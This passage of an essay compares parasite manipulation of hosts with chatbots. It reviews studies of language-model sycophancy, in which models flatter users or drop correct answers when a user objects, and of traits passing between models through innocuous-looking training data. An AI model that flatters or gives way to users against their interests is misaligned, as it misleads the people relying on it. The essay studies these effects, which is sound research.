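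*Toxoplasma* might instead act through hormones. In *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii Infected Rats*, House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) found that the smell of a cat changes activity in infected rats' brain areas for defensive behavior and activates pathways that normally respond to potential mates. Infected male rats also make more testosterone, which removes some of the chemical tags that regulate genes in the amygdala. *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction*, a 2026 review, reports that infected rodents are more willing to risk losing a reward, and that extra testosterone alone has the same effect on uninfected rodents.

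Even if testosterone is responsible, something must raise it. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, compare the state of the research to knowing that smoking raises dopamine, a signaling chemical involved in reward, without having discovered nicotine. They could not name any substance released by *Toxoplasma* that sets off the change. Without one, it is hard to rule out that the rat's own response to infection raises its testosterone.

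One candidate is an enzyme, made by *Toxoplasma*, that carries out a step in dopamine production. Earlier experiments in mice had provided evidence against it, because deleting one of the parasite's two genes for the enzyme didn't alter the effects on behavior. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues instead engineered parasites to make more of it. They divided 85 rats into five groups. One was uninfected, one was infected with an ordinary strain, and the other three were infected with engineered strains that made normal, moderately raised or greatly raised amounts of the enzyme. Each rat spent two and a half hours in a pen with four smells, much as in the experiment of 2000. Among the rats infected with engineered strains, those whose parasites made more of the enzyme spent more time near the cat urine.

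This is the best evidence so far that a particular parasite molecule contributes to the behavior, but it has gaps. The ordinary strain had the largest effect, even though it makes only a normal amount of the enzyme. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues suggest that genetic engineering weakened the other strains. They also left one rat out of their main results because it spent more than 95 percent of its time near the cat urine. That rat belonged to the engineered group without extra enzyme, and including it raised the group's average substantially, which makes the trend less clear. They measured dopamine in cells in a dish but not in the rats' brains.

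Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that mice remained unafraid of cat urine after their bodies had cleared most of the parasites. This suggests that the change in behavior may outlast the infection, and that the parasite may alter the brain early on rather than maintain the change by steadily releasing some substance.

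### Hyenas, wolves and people

Gering, Laubach and colleagues (2021), in *Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids in a wild host*, studied infection outside the laboratory, using three decades of records on spotted hyenas in Kenya. Infected cubs went closer to lions than uninfected cubs did, and lions killed them at a higher rate. Of the evidence on *Toxoplasma*, this comes closest to showing that infected animals die in encounters with the parasite's final host. But lions often don't eat the hyenas they kill, and the parasite gains nothing from those deaths.

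*Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore* (Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues, 2022) used 26 years of data on gray wolves in Yellowstone National Park. Wolves infected with *Toxoplasma* were 11 times more likely to leave their pack and more than 46 times more likely to become pack leaders. Infection was more common in wolves whose range overlapped more with that of cougars, which suggests that the wolves caught the parasite from cougars. Neither study infected any animals, so boldness could lead to infection rather than result from it, since a bold wolf or hyena may visit more places where cats have been. It is also unclear how leading a pack would help the parasite get into a cat.

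The broadest test in humans found little or no relation between *Toxoplasma* infection and mental illness, impulse control, personality or performance on tests of thinking and memory. In *Is Toxoplasma gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016) tested 837 members of a group that researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, have followed since birth. About 28 percent had antibodies against the parasite. The group represents everyone born in one city over one year, so the study avoids the bias of studies that recruit patients. But it is too small to rule out a modest effect on a rare illness, and Webster considers the link with schizophrenia well supported by repeated meta-analyses.

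Smaller studies of people have mixed results. *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection* describes one in which infected male students rated the smell of cat urine as more pleasant than uninfected men did. Another, mentioned in the 2026 review, found no link between infection and financial risk-taking in women. Any real effect on people today would almost certainly be a by-product, since cats hardly ever eat us. Webster says the same of California sea otters. Sharks were 3.7 times more likely to attack otters with brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma*, but the parasite can't reproduce sexually in a shark.

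### The climb and the bite

*Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a group of closely related fungi that infect carpenter ants and their relatives. A spore sticks to a foraging ant, and the fungus bores through the ant's outer shell and multiplies inside. The ant behaves more or less normally for some time. It then leaves the nest, wanders, climbs onto a plant and clamps its jaws into a leaf or twig, a bite known as the death grip. The ant soon dies, and the fungus grows a stalk out of its head or neck and drops spores on the ground, where other ants may pick them up.

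*Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes infected ants in a forest in Thailand. The ants live in the treetops, but infected ones walked about at random and had repeated convulsions, which made them fall and kept them from returning to the canopy. The bites came abruptly and clustered around noon. Because these ants come down from the trees before they bite, the usual description of a climb to a summit better fits ants that nest near the ground.

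Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009), in *The Life of a Dead Ant*, measured where the ants died in the same kind of forest. The bodies hung from the undersides of leaves about 25 centimeters above the soil, usually on the north side of small plants, where the temperature and humidity suited the fungus. When the researchers moved some of the dead ants out of the zone where they had bitten, the fungus did worse. The researchers thus measured the benefit to the parasite directly, which nobody has done for Toxoplasma in rats and cats.

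The ant also has to leave its nest for the fungus to spread. In *Long-term disease dynamics for a specialized parasite of ant societies*, Loreto, Elliot and colleagues (2014) took ants that the fungus had killed and placed them in nests in Brazil. The fungus did not develop far enough to spread, even in nests without live ants to remove the bodies.

### Inside the ant

The fungus does not appear to invade the ant's brain. Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks in behaviorally manipulated ants*, looked inside ants at the moment of the death grip. They shaved off extremely thin layers of tissue, photographed each exposed surface with an electron microscope, and trained a computer program to tell fungal cells from ant cells in the images. They then combined the images into three-dimensional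 models.

Fredericksen and colleagues found fungal cells throughout the ant's body, but none in the brain. Many had entered the muscles and formed networks around the muscle fibers. The team inferred that the fungus controls the body from outside the brain. In *Zombie ant death grip due to hypercontracted mandibular muscles* (2019), Mangold, Ishler and colleagues examined the jaw in more detail. The muscles were badly damaged and had contracted much too strongly, although the nerves leading to them seemed intact. This could explain how an ant's jaws stay locked after its death.

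The ant's brain may well be involved even though no fungus grows in it, because a contracted jaw muscle doesn't explain why the ant leaves its nest or where it goes. The fungus could release chemicals that reach the brain from nearby. In *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite*, De Bekker, Quevillon and colleagues (2014) grew the fungus next to ant brains in the laboratory and found that it released a different mixture of substances for each ant species. They identified a few substances that might affect behavior, but didn't show that any of them makes an ant climb or bite.

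The same researchers injected one North American strain into several species of ant to test how specific the manipulation is. The strain killed ants of every species, but only the species it infects in nature performed the death grip. This is strong evidence against the idea that biting is just what an ant does when a fungus is killing it. Boillat and colleagues questioned the comparable evidence for *Toxoplasma*, that infected animals lose their fear of cats but not of other things.

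### Forcing a movement and shifting the odds

The two parasites also differ in how much control they have over their hosts. By the time an ant bites, the fungus has filled its body and destroyed much of its muscle, and the bite is its last act. The bite is so unusual that an observer can recognize it in a single ant.

An infected rat may live for many months, eating, mating and learning like any other rat. In the circular arena, infected rats spent about 17 percent of their time in the quadrant with bobcat urine, and uninfected rats about 10 percent. Both groups were there less than the 25 percent expected from random wandering. Researchers can detect the effect only by comparing groups, not by watching a single rat for a minute. Any benefit to the parasite is also an average effect, because most of what the rat does has nothing to do with cats.

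If chatbots manipulate people at all, they do it much more like *Toxoplasma* than like *Ophiocordyceps*. A person who enjoys a chatbot's praise can still close the app, ask a friend or switch to another product. Flattery could at most make some of these choices a little less likely, but across hundreds of millions of users, that small effect could determine which model a firm keeps.

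## Telling manipulation from a side effect of infection

A parasite can benefit from a change in its host without having evolved to cause that change. Suppose a worm that matures in foxes makes rabbits feverish and slow, so foxes catch them more often. The slowness helps the worm spread, but many infections make animals slow, including some whose parasites die when a predator eats the host. This worm might cause the same fever even if foxes didn't exist. The slowness is manipulation only if it became or stayed common because worms that caused more of it left more descendants.

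### Illness, defense and coincidence

The simplest alternative to manipulation is that the host behaves differently because it is ill. For example, *Toxoplasma* may make mice bold merely by inflaming their brains. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, a review of how insects resist disease through behavior, mentions the nickname "boring by-product" for this kind of explanation.

Researchers can sometimes test whether a particular side effect explains a change in behavior. Sticklebacks with a certain tapeworm take more risks when they look for food, perhaps because the tapeworm absorbs their nutrients and leaves them hungry. In an earlier experiment, healthy sticklebacks that had gone three days without food behaved much like infected ones. *How cunning is the puppet-master?* reports that infected sticklebacks were bold even when they had just eaten their fill, so hunger alone probably doesn't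 explain their boldness. But its experiment included few uninfected fish and starved them for only a day.

A changed behavior may also be a defense that evolved because it helps the host. Many cold-blooded animals move somewhere warmer when infected, and this "behavioral fever" can kill the parasite. Some changes may benefit both host and parasite.

Finally, infection and odd behavior may occur together without the infection causing the behavior. Predators may prefer large, old prey, which have had more time to pick up parasites. Unusual behavior may also expose an animal to infection. Counts can also be biased. In one study, infected voles made up a surprisingly high share of the voles that kestrels ate, but infected voles may just have been harder for the researchers to trap, which would make them look rarer in the wild than they were.

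### Poulin's criteria

The parasitologist Robert Poulin thought that his colleagues were relying on intuition when they called changes in behavior adaptive. His paper *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals* (1995) proposed four criteria for judging whether a change is an adaptation. The change should be complex, since complex traits are unlikely to arise by chance. It should appear designed for a purpose. It is more likely to be an adaptation if it has arisen independently in several lineages of hosts or parasites. And researchers must show that it increases the fitness of the host or the parasite (roughly, how many descendants it leaves).

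Few of the published examples met more than two of these criteria. Most were simple increases or decreases in something the animal already did, and for most, nobody had shown a gain in fitness. The death grip of ants infected with *Ophiocordyceps* fits the criteria unusually well, because the behavior is elaborate and the fungus grows worse when researchers move the dead ant elsewhere.

The criteria have weaknesses. A simple change can also be an adaptation if it gets the parasite where it needs to go. Signs of design are partly a matter of judgment, and a biologist who knows a parasite's life cycle can usually think of a purpose for whatever the host does. Independent origins are weak evidence when the behavior is a common response to illness, because that response would appear in many lineages even without manipulation.

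*Wolbachia-Driven Memory Loss in a Parasitic Wasp Increases Superparasitism* applies the criteria to a bacterium that infects tiny wasps. The wasps lay their eggs inside other insects' eggs, and infected females are more likely than uninfected ones to choose an egg that already contains a wasp's young. This gives the bacterium a chance to pass between wasp families, but the crowded young compete and may die. The same tendency occurs in two related wasp species, which counts toward the criterion of independent origins. The study treats the parasite's gain in fitness as clearly the most important criterion.

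A fitness gain alone doesn't show that a behavior is manipulation either. Poulin's wording allows the gain to go to the host, so a fever that kills the parasite would count as adaptive, as he intended, even though it isn't manipulation. A gain for the parasite today also doesn't show why the behavior exists. *The Adaptiveness of Host Behavioural Manipulation Assessed Using Tinbergen's Four Questions* reconsiders the criteria using the biologist Niko Tinbergen's questions about any behavior: how it works, how it develops, what it is good for and how it evolved. Poulin's list deals mainly with the last two. The article urges researchers to study a behavior's immediate causes as well as its evolution.

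### Killifish and birds

The California killifish, a small salt-marsh fish, carries the flatworm *Euhaplorchis californiensis*. The worm begins life in a snail, then moves to a killifish and forms cysts on its brain. It matures in a bird that eats the fish. Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, watched 18 infected and 6 uninfected fish in an aquarium without knowing which fish were infected. In half an hour, infected fish made an average of 21 conspicuous movements, such as dashing to the surface or turning one side upward, compared with 5.3 for uninfected fish.

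Lafferty and Morris then put 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish into each of two pens in a lagoon. Herons and egrets could feed in one pen, and netting kept them out of the other. After 20 days, the netted pen had lost four infected fish and three uninfected ones, while the open pen had lost 51 infected fish and four uninfected ones. Lafferty and Morris subtracted the losses in the netted pen and estimated that birds had eaten 47 of 91 infected fish and 1 of 50 uninfected fish.

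They calculated that an infected fish was about 31 times as likely as an uninfected one to be eaten by a bird. The figure was about 10 under the more cautious assumption that birds had taken every fish missing from the open pen. The higher estimate depends on birds having eaten a single uninfected fish, and would have been roughly half as large if they had eaten two. Even so, the difference is far too big to be chance. Nobody has done this kind of predation test with rats and cats.

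The infected and uninfected fish came from different places, which might have made them behave differently. But even within the infected population, birds took 37 of the 46 fish with the most cysts and only 10 of the 45 with fewer. Lafferty and Morris doubted that the fish were surfacing to warm themselves or find food, because the aquarium was no warmer at the top and the fish had plenty to eat. They acknowledged that hundreds of cysts pressing on a brain might be enough to alter behavior.

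Lafferty and Morris (1996) found that infected killifish behaved conspicuously about four times as often as uninfected ones, but they had tried and failed to infect healthy fish, so they couldn't be sure that the worm caused the behavior. Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023) raised killifish from eggs and exposed some of them to the worm 52 times before they were eight months old. Their paper, *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors*, reports that infection increased conspicuous behavior 1.8-fold overall, and that the effect varied between behaviors and dates. They suggest that the manipulation may be most apparent when a predator attacks, and no predators attacked the fish in their tanks.

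A second flatworm, which lives in the fish's muscles, increased conspicuous behavior 2.5-fold, so a parasite doesn't have to live on the brain to have this effect. The second worm also matures in birds that eat the fish, which means both worms could be manipulating their host. A parasite that gains nothing when a bird eats the fish would make a better comparison, because any effect it had on behavior would have to be a by-product of infection.

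### Cane toads and lungworms

The cane toad's lungworm benefits from keeping its host alive. Adult worms live in the toad's lungs, their young leave in its feces, and the next generation infects other toads from moist soil. In *Survival of the feces*, Finnerty, Shine and Brown (2018) gave a deworming drug to some infected toads in Australia and a harmless solution to others. They gave uninfected toads the same two treatments to check whether the drug itself changed behavior.

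In a box that was hot at one end and cool at the other, toads infected with worms had an average body temperature of 31°C, compared with 20.3°C for dewormed toads. The infected toads left 83 percent of their feces in their water dish, compared with 26 percent for the dewormed toads. To study toads in the wild, the researchers fed them fluorescent powder and searched for their feces at night with an ultraviolet lamp. Infected toads had defecated an average of 14.2 meters from the water, compared with 36.4 meters for dewormed toads.

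Infected toads' habit of seeking warmth and water should help the worm. They shed 162 larvae per gram of feces when warm and 115 when cool. After three days, feces on damp sand contained 183 living larvae per gram, compared with 12 on dry sand. Finnerty and colleagues argue that general sickness wouldn't make a toad seek warmth and water, and that a fever meant to kill the worms shouldn't increase their output.

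The evidence for manipulation is stronger for the toads' attraction to warmth than for their attraction to water. Infected toads produced wetter feces, and Finnerty and colleagues suggest that this water loss may explain why the toads stayed near the lagoon. A thirsty toad that spends more time in its water dish will probably also defecate there more often, whether or not this helps the worm. The attraction to warmth is harder to explain as a by-product of infection, but the researchers kept toads at each temperature for only three days, and a longer fever might still harm the worms. They also note that nobody has yet linked the toads' behavior to the worms' lifetime reproduction.

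### What 207 studies of worms found

Hafer-Hahmann combined 1,635 observations from 207 studies of parasitic worms that reach their next host when it eats the current one. The studies covered 82 kinds of parasite and 80 kinds of host. Each effect is the difference between the averages for infected and uninfected hosts, divided by the typical spread among individuals. A positive effect means infected hosts seemed easier for predators to catch.

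The overall effect was 0.46, but it was 0.72 for worms that were ready for their next host and 0.08, not clearly different from zero, for worms too young to survive the move. If the measurements follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.72 means that a randomly chosen infected host would seem easier to catch than a randomly chosen uninfected one about 69 percent of the time. The 32 papers that directly measured predation on hosts with mature worms gave a larger but less certain estimate of 1.04.

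We would expect this timing from manipulation, since a worm gains nothing if a predator eats its host too soon. But a mature worm is often bigger and may just do more damage. Clearer evidence would be a worm that made its host more cautious at first and bolder later. Some species do this, but the average across species didn't show it.

The effect was also larger when the right predator or some sign of it was present (0.63) than when there was no predator (0.29). A parasite might save its host's energy by changing the host's behavior only when a predator is near, but researchers also can't see an animal fail to flee when there is nothing to flee from.

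Mature worms had a weaker effect in hosts that researchers infected (0.47) than in hosts that caught the worms naturally (0.85), although including this distinction didn't clearly improve the statistical model. Some of the effect in naturally infected hosts may therefore come from animals that already behaved differently and got infected as a result. Wild hosts may also carry more worms, or have carried them for longer. Hafer-Hahmann found strong signs that studies with the expected result were more likely to be published, and adjusted the estimates for this.

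The analysis can't show how much of the effect is manipulation. Because biologists disagree about how to exclude side effects, Hafer-Hahmann counted any change in behavior that would plausibly help the worm reach its next host. Related parasites were hardly more alike in their effects than unrelated ones. This fits the view that manipulation has evolved many times, but illness could produce a similar pattern.

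### The missing link

Nobody has firmly connected *Toxoplasma* to the change in its host's hormones, and Herbison and colleagues consider this gap typical of the field. A parasite might cause a change in an infected animal's hormones or brain chemistry, but so might the animal's immune response or its body's efforts to restore its normal balance. According to *Lessons in Mind Control* (2017), reports of possible manipulation far outnumber real attempts to find out how it works.

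The jewel wasp is one of the few parasites whose method of changing its host's behavior is known. It stings a cockroach in the brain, and its venom interferes with nerve cells that the cockroach needs to start walking on its own. The wasp can then lead it to a burrow. For other parasites, Herbison and colleagues suggest looking for genes that become active in the parasite when the host's behavior changes, then following what those genes produce.

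Finding such a substance would show that the parasite causes the change and rule out many explanations based on the host's own response. It wouldn't quite prove manipulation, because a parasite's waste products could also affect a brain. Biologists would still need to know whether parasites that release more of the substance spread more. Manipulation might also occur without any special substance, if a parasite evolves to exploit a response its host already has.

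### Morgan's Canon and the nylon implant

Starks (2026), in *Zombies without puppeteers*, makes a similar point about paper wasps. The parasitic insect *Xenos vesparum* lives in the wasp's abdomen. Infected workers, which popular accounts call zombies, leave their nest, gather with others, survive the winter and join established nests in spring, where the parasite can infect the young. Some healthy females also leave their nests early, gather, overwinter and later take over or join nests that others have built. The parasite may therefore only have to trigger behavior the wasp is already capable of.

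Starks applies to parasites a version of Morgan's Canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough. Before assuming that a parasite sends a special signal to its host's brain, Starks argues, biologists should ask whether the host's ordinary response to injury or infection would produce the behavior. Starks calls that possibility "passive manipulation" and wants it to be the default hypothesis.

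In a pilot experiment, Starks's laboratory inserted a two-millimeter piece of sterile nylon into the abdomens of wasps, roughly where the parasite would stick out. Six of 13 wasps with implants deserted their nests, compared with one of 13 handled the same way but not given implants. Wasps with implants also seemed to use less energy, though Starks had only archived figures and notes for this result, not the full data. The samples were small, and by a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a difference in desertion this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. If the effect is real, a lifeless object can produce the first part of the infected wasp's behavior, but the experiment gives no evidence about the gathering or the winter survival.

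According to Starks, the outcome can be "strongly adaptive for the parasite" even when the host's response is generic. A parasite might begin by triggering such a response and later evolve ways to strengthen or prolong it. Starks also suggests that a generic response would appear once infection passed some threshold, whereas active control might increase with the number of parasites. The killifish fit the second pattern, since the most heavily infected fish behaved most conspicuously, but more cysts could also do more damage.

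A generic response is therefore compatible with manipulation as long as selection has acted on the parasite's ability to trigger it. If every *Xenos* triggers the same response by taking up space, and no variant has ever gained by triggering more of it, the benefit is a by-product. If variants that provoke more desertion spread further, desertion can become an adaptation of the parasite even though the wasp supplies all the behavior. Similarly, a chatbot can benefit from people's ordinary liking for praise without any special means of control, so it matters more whether variants that draw on that liking have spread because of it.

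### Five conditions for an AI trait

For a trait of an AI model to count as host manipulation, it has to meet five conditions, each of which corresponds to something biologists test in parasites:

1. Variants of the model differ in the trait and pass it on. This comes from Lewontin's requirements of variation and heredity. Biologists test it by comparing strains or by selective breeding, and Hafer-Hahmann cites an experiment in which manipulation responded quickly to selection.
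2. The trait changes what people do. Weinersmith and colleagues tested the equivalent in killifish by infecting them, and Finnerty and colleagues tested it in toads by removing their worms.
3. The change in what people do leads to more copies of the model. This is Poulin's fitness criterion, applied to the parasite. The closest biological test is the experiment with birds and pens, which measured how many infected fish reached the next host.
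4. The trait arose or persists because it leads to more copies. This comes from the attempt to rule out by-products, host defenses and coincidence. Poulin's other three criteria offer indirect evidence, and controls such as the nylon implant test particular alternatives.
5. The trait runs against the interests of the people whose behavior it changes. Biologists test this by measuring what the behavior costs the host, such as the wasp young that die when infected mothers crowd them together.

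The fifth condition separates manipulation from mutual benefit, which can look very similar. Lafferty and Morris describe a flatworm that turns the polyps of a coral into swollen pink lumps. Butterfly fish, in which the worm matures, eat these lumps more often than healthy polyps. Yet infected corals did better when the fish could feed on them, because a colony can regrow the damaged polyps it loses, so both the worm and the coral benefit. Similarly, a chatbot could succeed because its encouragement kept people studying a language they wanted to learn. It could meet the first four conditions, but it would be a mutualist.

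## AI models as reproducers that others copy

People can choose a flattering chatbot over a blunt one only if chatbots differ in how much they flatter, and the choice has a lasting effect only if later models resemble the chosen one. The first condition for host manipulation requires both this variation and this resemblance. Testing it requires first deciding what counts as a model's offspring, which is harder for an AI model than for a worm.

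### Viruses, parasites and files

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) describes reproduction as the production of a new individual, mainly by particular earlier individuals of broadly the same kind. *Individuals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) classifies reproducers by whose machinery reproduces them. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it carries its own machinery. An animal is a collective reproducer because it consists of cells that can reproduce. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers because they depend entirely on outside machinery. A virus has to enter a cell and induce it to copy the virus's genetic material and make the virus's protein coat.

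A model's weights fit the description of a reproducer that others copy well, since a computer can copy the file without running the model. Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which compares genes to a page on a photocopier. We care about the text on the page, even though the photocopier does all the copying.

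People copy AI models on purpose, using computers, but human help doesn't rule out reproduction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a similar case in a 2011 exchange about Godfrey-Smith's book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues). He imagined a couple who have their genomes sequenced. A program mixes the two sequences, a laboratory builds DNA from the result, and the DNA goes into an egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the child would be the couple's offspring, though he doubted that this made inheritance a matter of information. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* argues that genomes assembled in a laboratory belong to the same lineage as the natural genomes they imitate, and calls the process scaffolded reproduction.

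The comparison with parasites, however, blurs the difference between copying a parasite and spreading it to new hosts. *Toxoplasma* divides using its own machinery, so an infected rat's boldness affects only whether the parasite reaches a cat. A virus needs its host's cells to copy it. The rabies virus uses a dog for both copying and spreading, since the dog's cells make new viruses and its bite delivers them.

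Engineers and datacenters copy a model's file, much as a cell copies a virus. Users' ratings, subscriptions and recommendations affect which file the engineers copy and where it goes, much as a rat's behavior affects where *Toxoplasma* goes. Flattery can plausibly influence only the choices of users and engineers, because a server copies a flattering model no faster than a blunt one of the same size. By contrast, some of Spiegelman's RNA mutants sped up the copying itself. The nearest equivalent among models would be a smaller file, which is cheaper to store and run.

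### What counts as a copy

Several different events can leave more copies of a model in the world, or keep existing ones there:

| Event | Who decides | What the result inherits | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers keep a checkpoint | Engineers, or a script they set up | All the weights at that moment | Survival; reproduction if they train several new versions from it |
| A firm releases a variant | Managers and engineers, often after user tests | All the weights | Survival of one variant over its rivals, usually followed by growth |
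| A datacenter starts more instances (running copies) | The firm's software, in response to demand | All the weights | Growth |
| A developer downloads and fine-tunes the weights | The developer | Most of the model's structure and abilities, with changes | Reproduction with variation |
| A developer trains a successor on the model's outputs | The developer who picks the "teacher" | Some of its behavior, but not necessarily any weights | Reproduction in a looser sense |
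| A firm keeps a model in service | The firm, sometimes under pressure from customers | Everything, since the model stays the same | Survival |

Whether the extra instances count as growth rather than reproduction is debatable. Godfrey-Smith notes that all Red Delicious apple trees derive from one tree in Iowa, and some biologists would count them as parts of a single scattered individual. He rejects this as a general rule. If identical copies never counted as offspring, bacteria wouldn't reproduce when they divided, and two strains competing in a dish wouldn't undergo selection.

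A better reason to treat instances as growth is that they normally leave no descendants. The datacenter starts each one from the stored file, not from another instance. Godfrey-Smith similarly argues that an advantage one cell in an animal's body gains over its neighbors has little long-term effect unless the cell belongs to the line that produces eggs or sperm. If one instance happens to charm its user, that doesn't make the next instance more charming. The conversation affects later models only if it changes what the firm does with the stored file, for example because the user's rating enters the training data.

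*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes training from evolution. It treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve, and training within one model as its development. On this view, checkpoints from a single training run are more like stages in one individual's growth than successive generations.

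Another difficulty arises when a firm replaces each model with exactly one successor. Godfrey-Smith compares reproduction with metamorphosis, in which one "parent" can have at most one "offspring". Without multiplication, some individuals can do better than others only if the population shrinks. A firm avoids this problem when it multiplies a model by training several candidates from it and discards most of them. The firm then determines which candidates can have descendants by choosing which to release.

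Family trees are easiest to see among models whose weights anyone can download. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Reproductive success among models can be very uneven. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. Five of the 18 were fine-tuned models and the rest were compressed versions.

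Laufer and colleagues found that related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. Yet two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its offspring, which isn't what one would expect from asexual reproduction with small random errors. Developers seem to change models quickly and in similar directions. The study compared the descriptions developers attach to models, such as license, language and task, so it doesn't show that the models behave alike.

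### Sycophancy from one stage to the next

Researchers can test whether fine-tuned models inherit sycophancy by measuring it at successive stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it in three open models, using three tests. After fine-tuning on example conversations alone, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training, so preference training mostly passed on an existing tendency.

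Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each model a short moral dilemma and an answer they had written for it, then had the user disagree. In most lineages, models already tended to give way before the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Between the base model and the released one, the rate at which a contrary opinion overturned the answer typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

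The particular questions on which a model gave in to pressure were much less stable. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for a version of the model Tülu 3, after allowing for how models answered without pressure. Predicting from the checkpoint produced by the model's own preference training removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while predicting from a sibling trained differently from the same base removed only 19 percent. A lineage can therefore stay about equally sycophantic while the situations that bring out the sycophancy change.

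Some kinds of sycophancy may also arise later than others. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted toward an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their own answers when a user simply objected, while every model with further training was more likely to drop them. This seems to conflict with Huang and Cai's result. One possible reason is that Yao and colleagues tested answers the models had chosen themselves, and a model may be less likely to drop those than an answer someone else wrote for it.

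These studies measure agreement, so they provide little evidence about whether praise passes from one model to the next. They also compare stages within a lineage, and the stages might be alike because each kind of training independently encourages agreement. A more direct test of heredity would compare the offspring of different parents, as breeders do.

### Inheritance through outputs

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) came close to such a breeding experiment in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose preference training moves it toward the better of two answers. For many of these pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the better answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the worse. The large model presumably writes better answers, but it is also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon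 a correct answer when a user objects.

OLMo 3 abandoned 12 percent of its correct answers under pressure before preference training and 32 percent afterward. When Blank and colleagues trained it only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate was 35 percent. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Almost none of the training examples showed a user correcting a fact, and the few that did contained no sycophantic agreement, so the tendency passed through a very large number of answers that looked harmless.

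Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models using different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Biologists estimate heritability in a similar way, by plotting offspring's traits against their parents'. Unusually, though, the student mainly inherits the difference between its teachers. When the researchers trained the student only to imitate the preferred answers, its sycophancy rose less than half as much.

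A trait can even pass from one model to another through data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes picked up the teacher's liking for cats.

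Studies disagree on whether models must share a common ancestor for a trait to pass between them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a liking for owls passes between models derived from the same base, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which studied base models, found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or design.

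It is also unclear how often subliminal learning would happen in ordinary training. Many of the experiments used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to this method, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect doesn't require it.

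Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a liking for owls through ten generations of models in three lineages. In each lineage, they trained a first teacher model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. Each copy then served as the teacher for the next. When they asked the models to choose an animal, the first teachers always mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6 percent after one step and 21.1 percent after ten. From the first step to the tenth, each generation's rate averaged about 90 percent of the previous generation's. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the lineages for having teachers that produced a lot of usable data.

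A trait that fades by a tenth each generation could still spread if people consistently favored models that had more of it. Without that preference, it would gradually become rare. Training could also strengthen a trait, as Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They trained chains of models, each on its predecessor's writing, starting with traits that included sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for people. But the traits mostly held steady or faded when they restarted each round from the original model and trained it only to imitate the previous model's answers.

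Roe and colleagues got a different result with preference training. They continued each round from the previous model and always treated the latest model's answers as better than the original's, and some traits grew stronger from round to round. Starting again from the original model removed most of this growth. The preference experiments didn't include sycophancy, and they used an automatic rule in place of users. Roe and colleagues still consider sycophancy a natural candidate for such growth, because users may consistently prefer agreement.

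### Language models that copy themselves

In all these experiments, people ran the training and chose what to copy. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) gave small language models a larger part in their own reproduction. Each model had a "genome", a piece of text that was also a computer program. Running the program built a new model and trained it to output the same text. The new model's output then served as the program for the next generation, and any mistakes in it were mutations.

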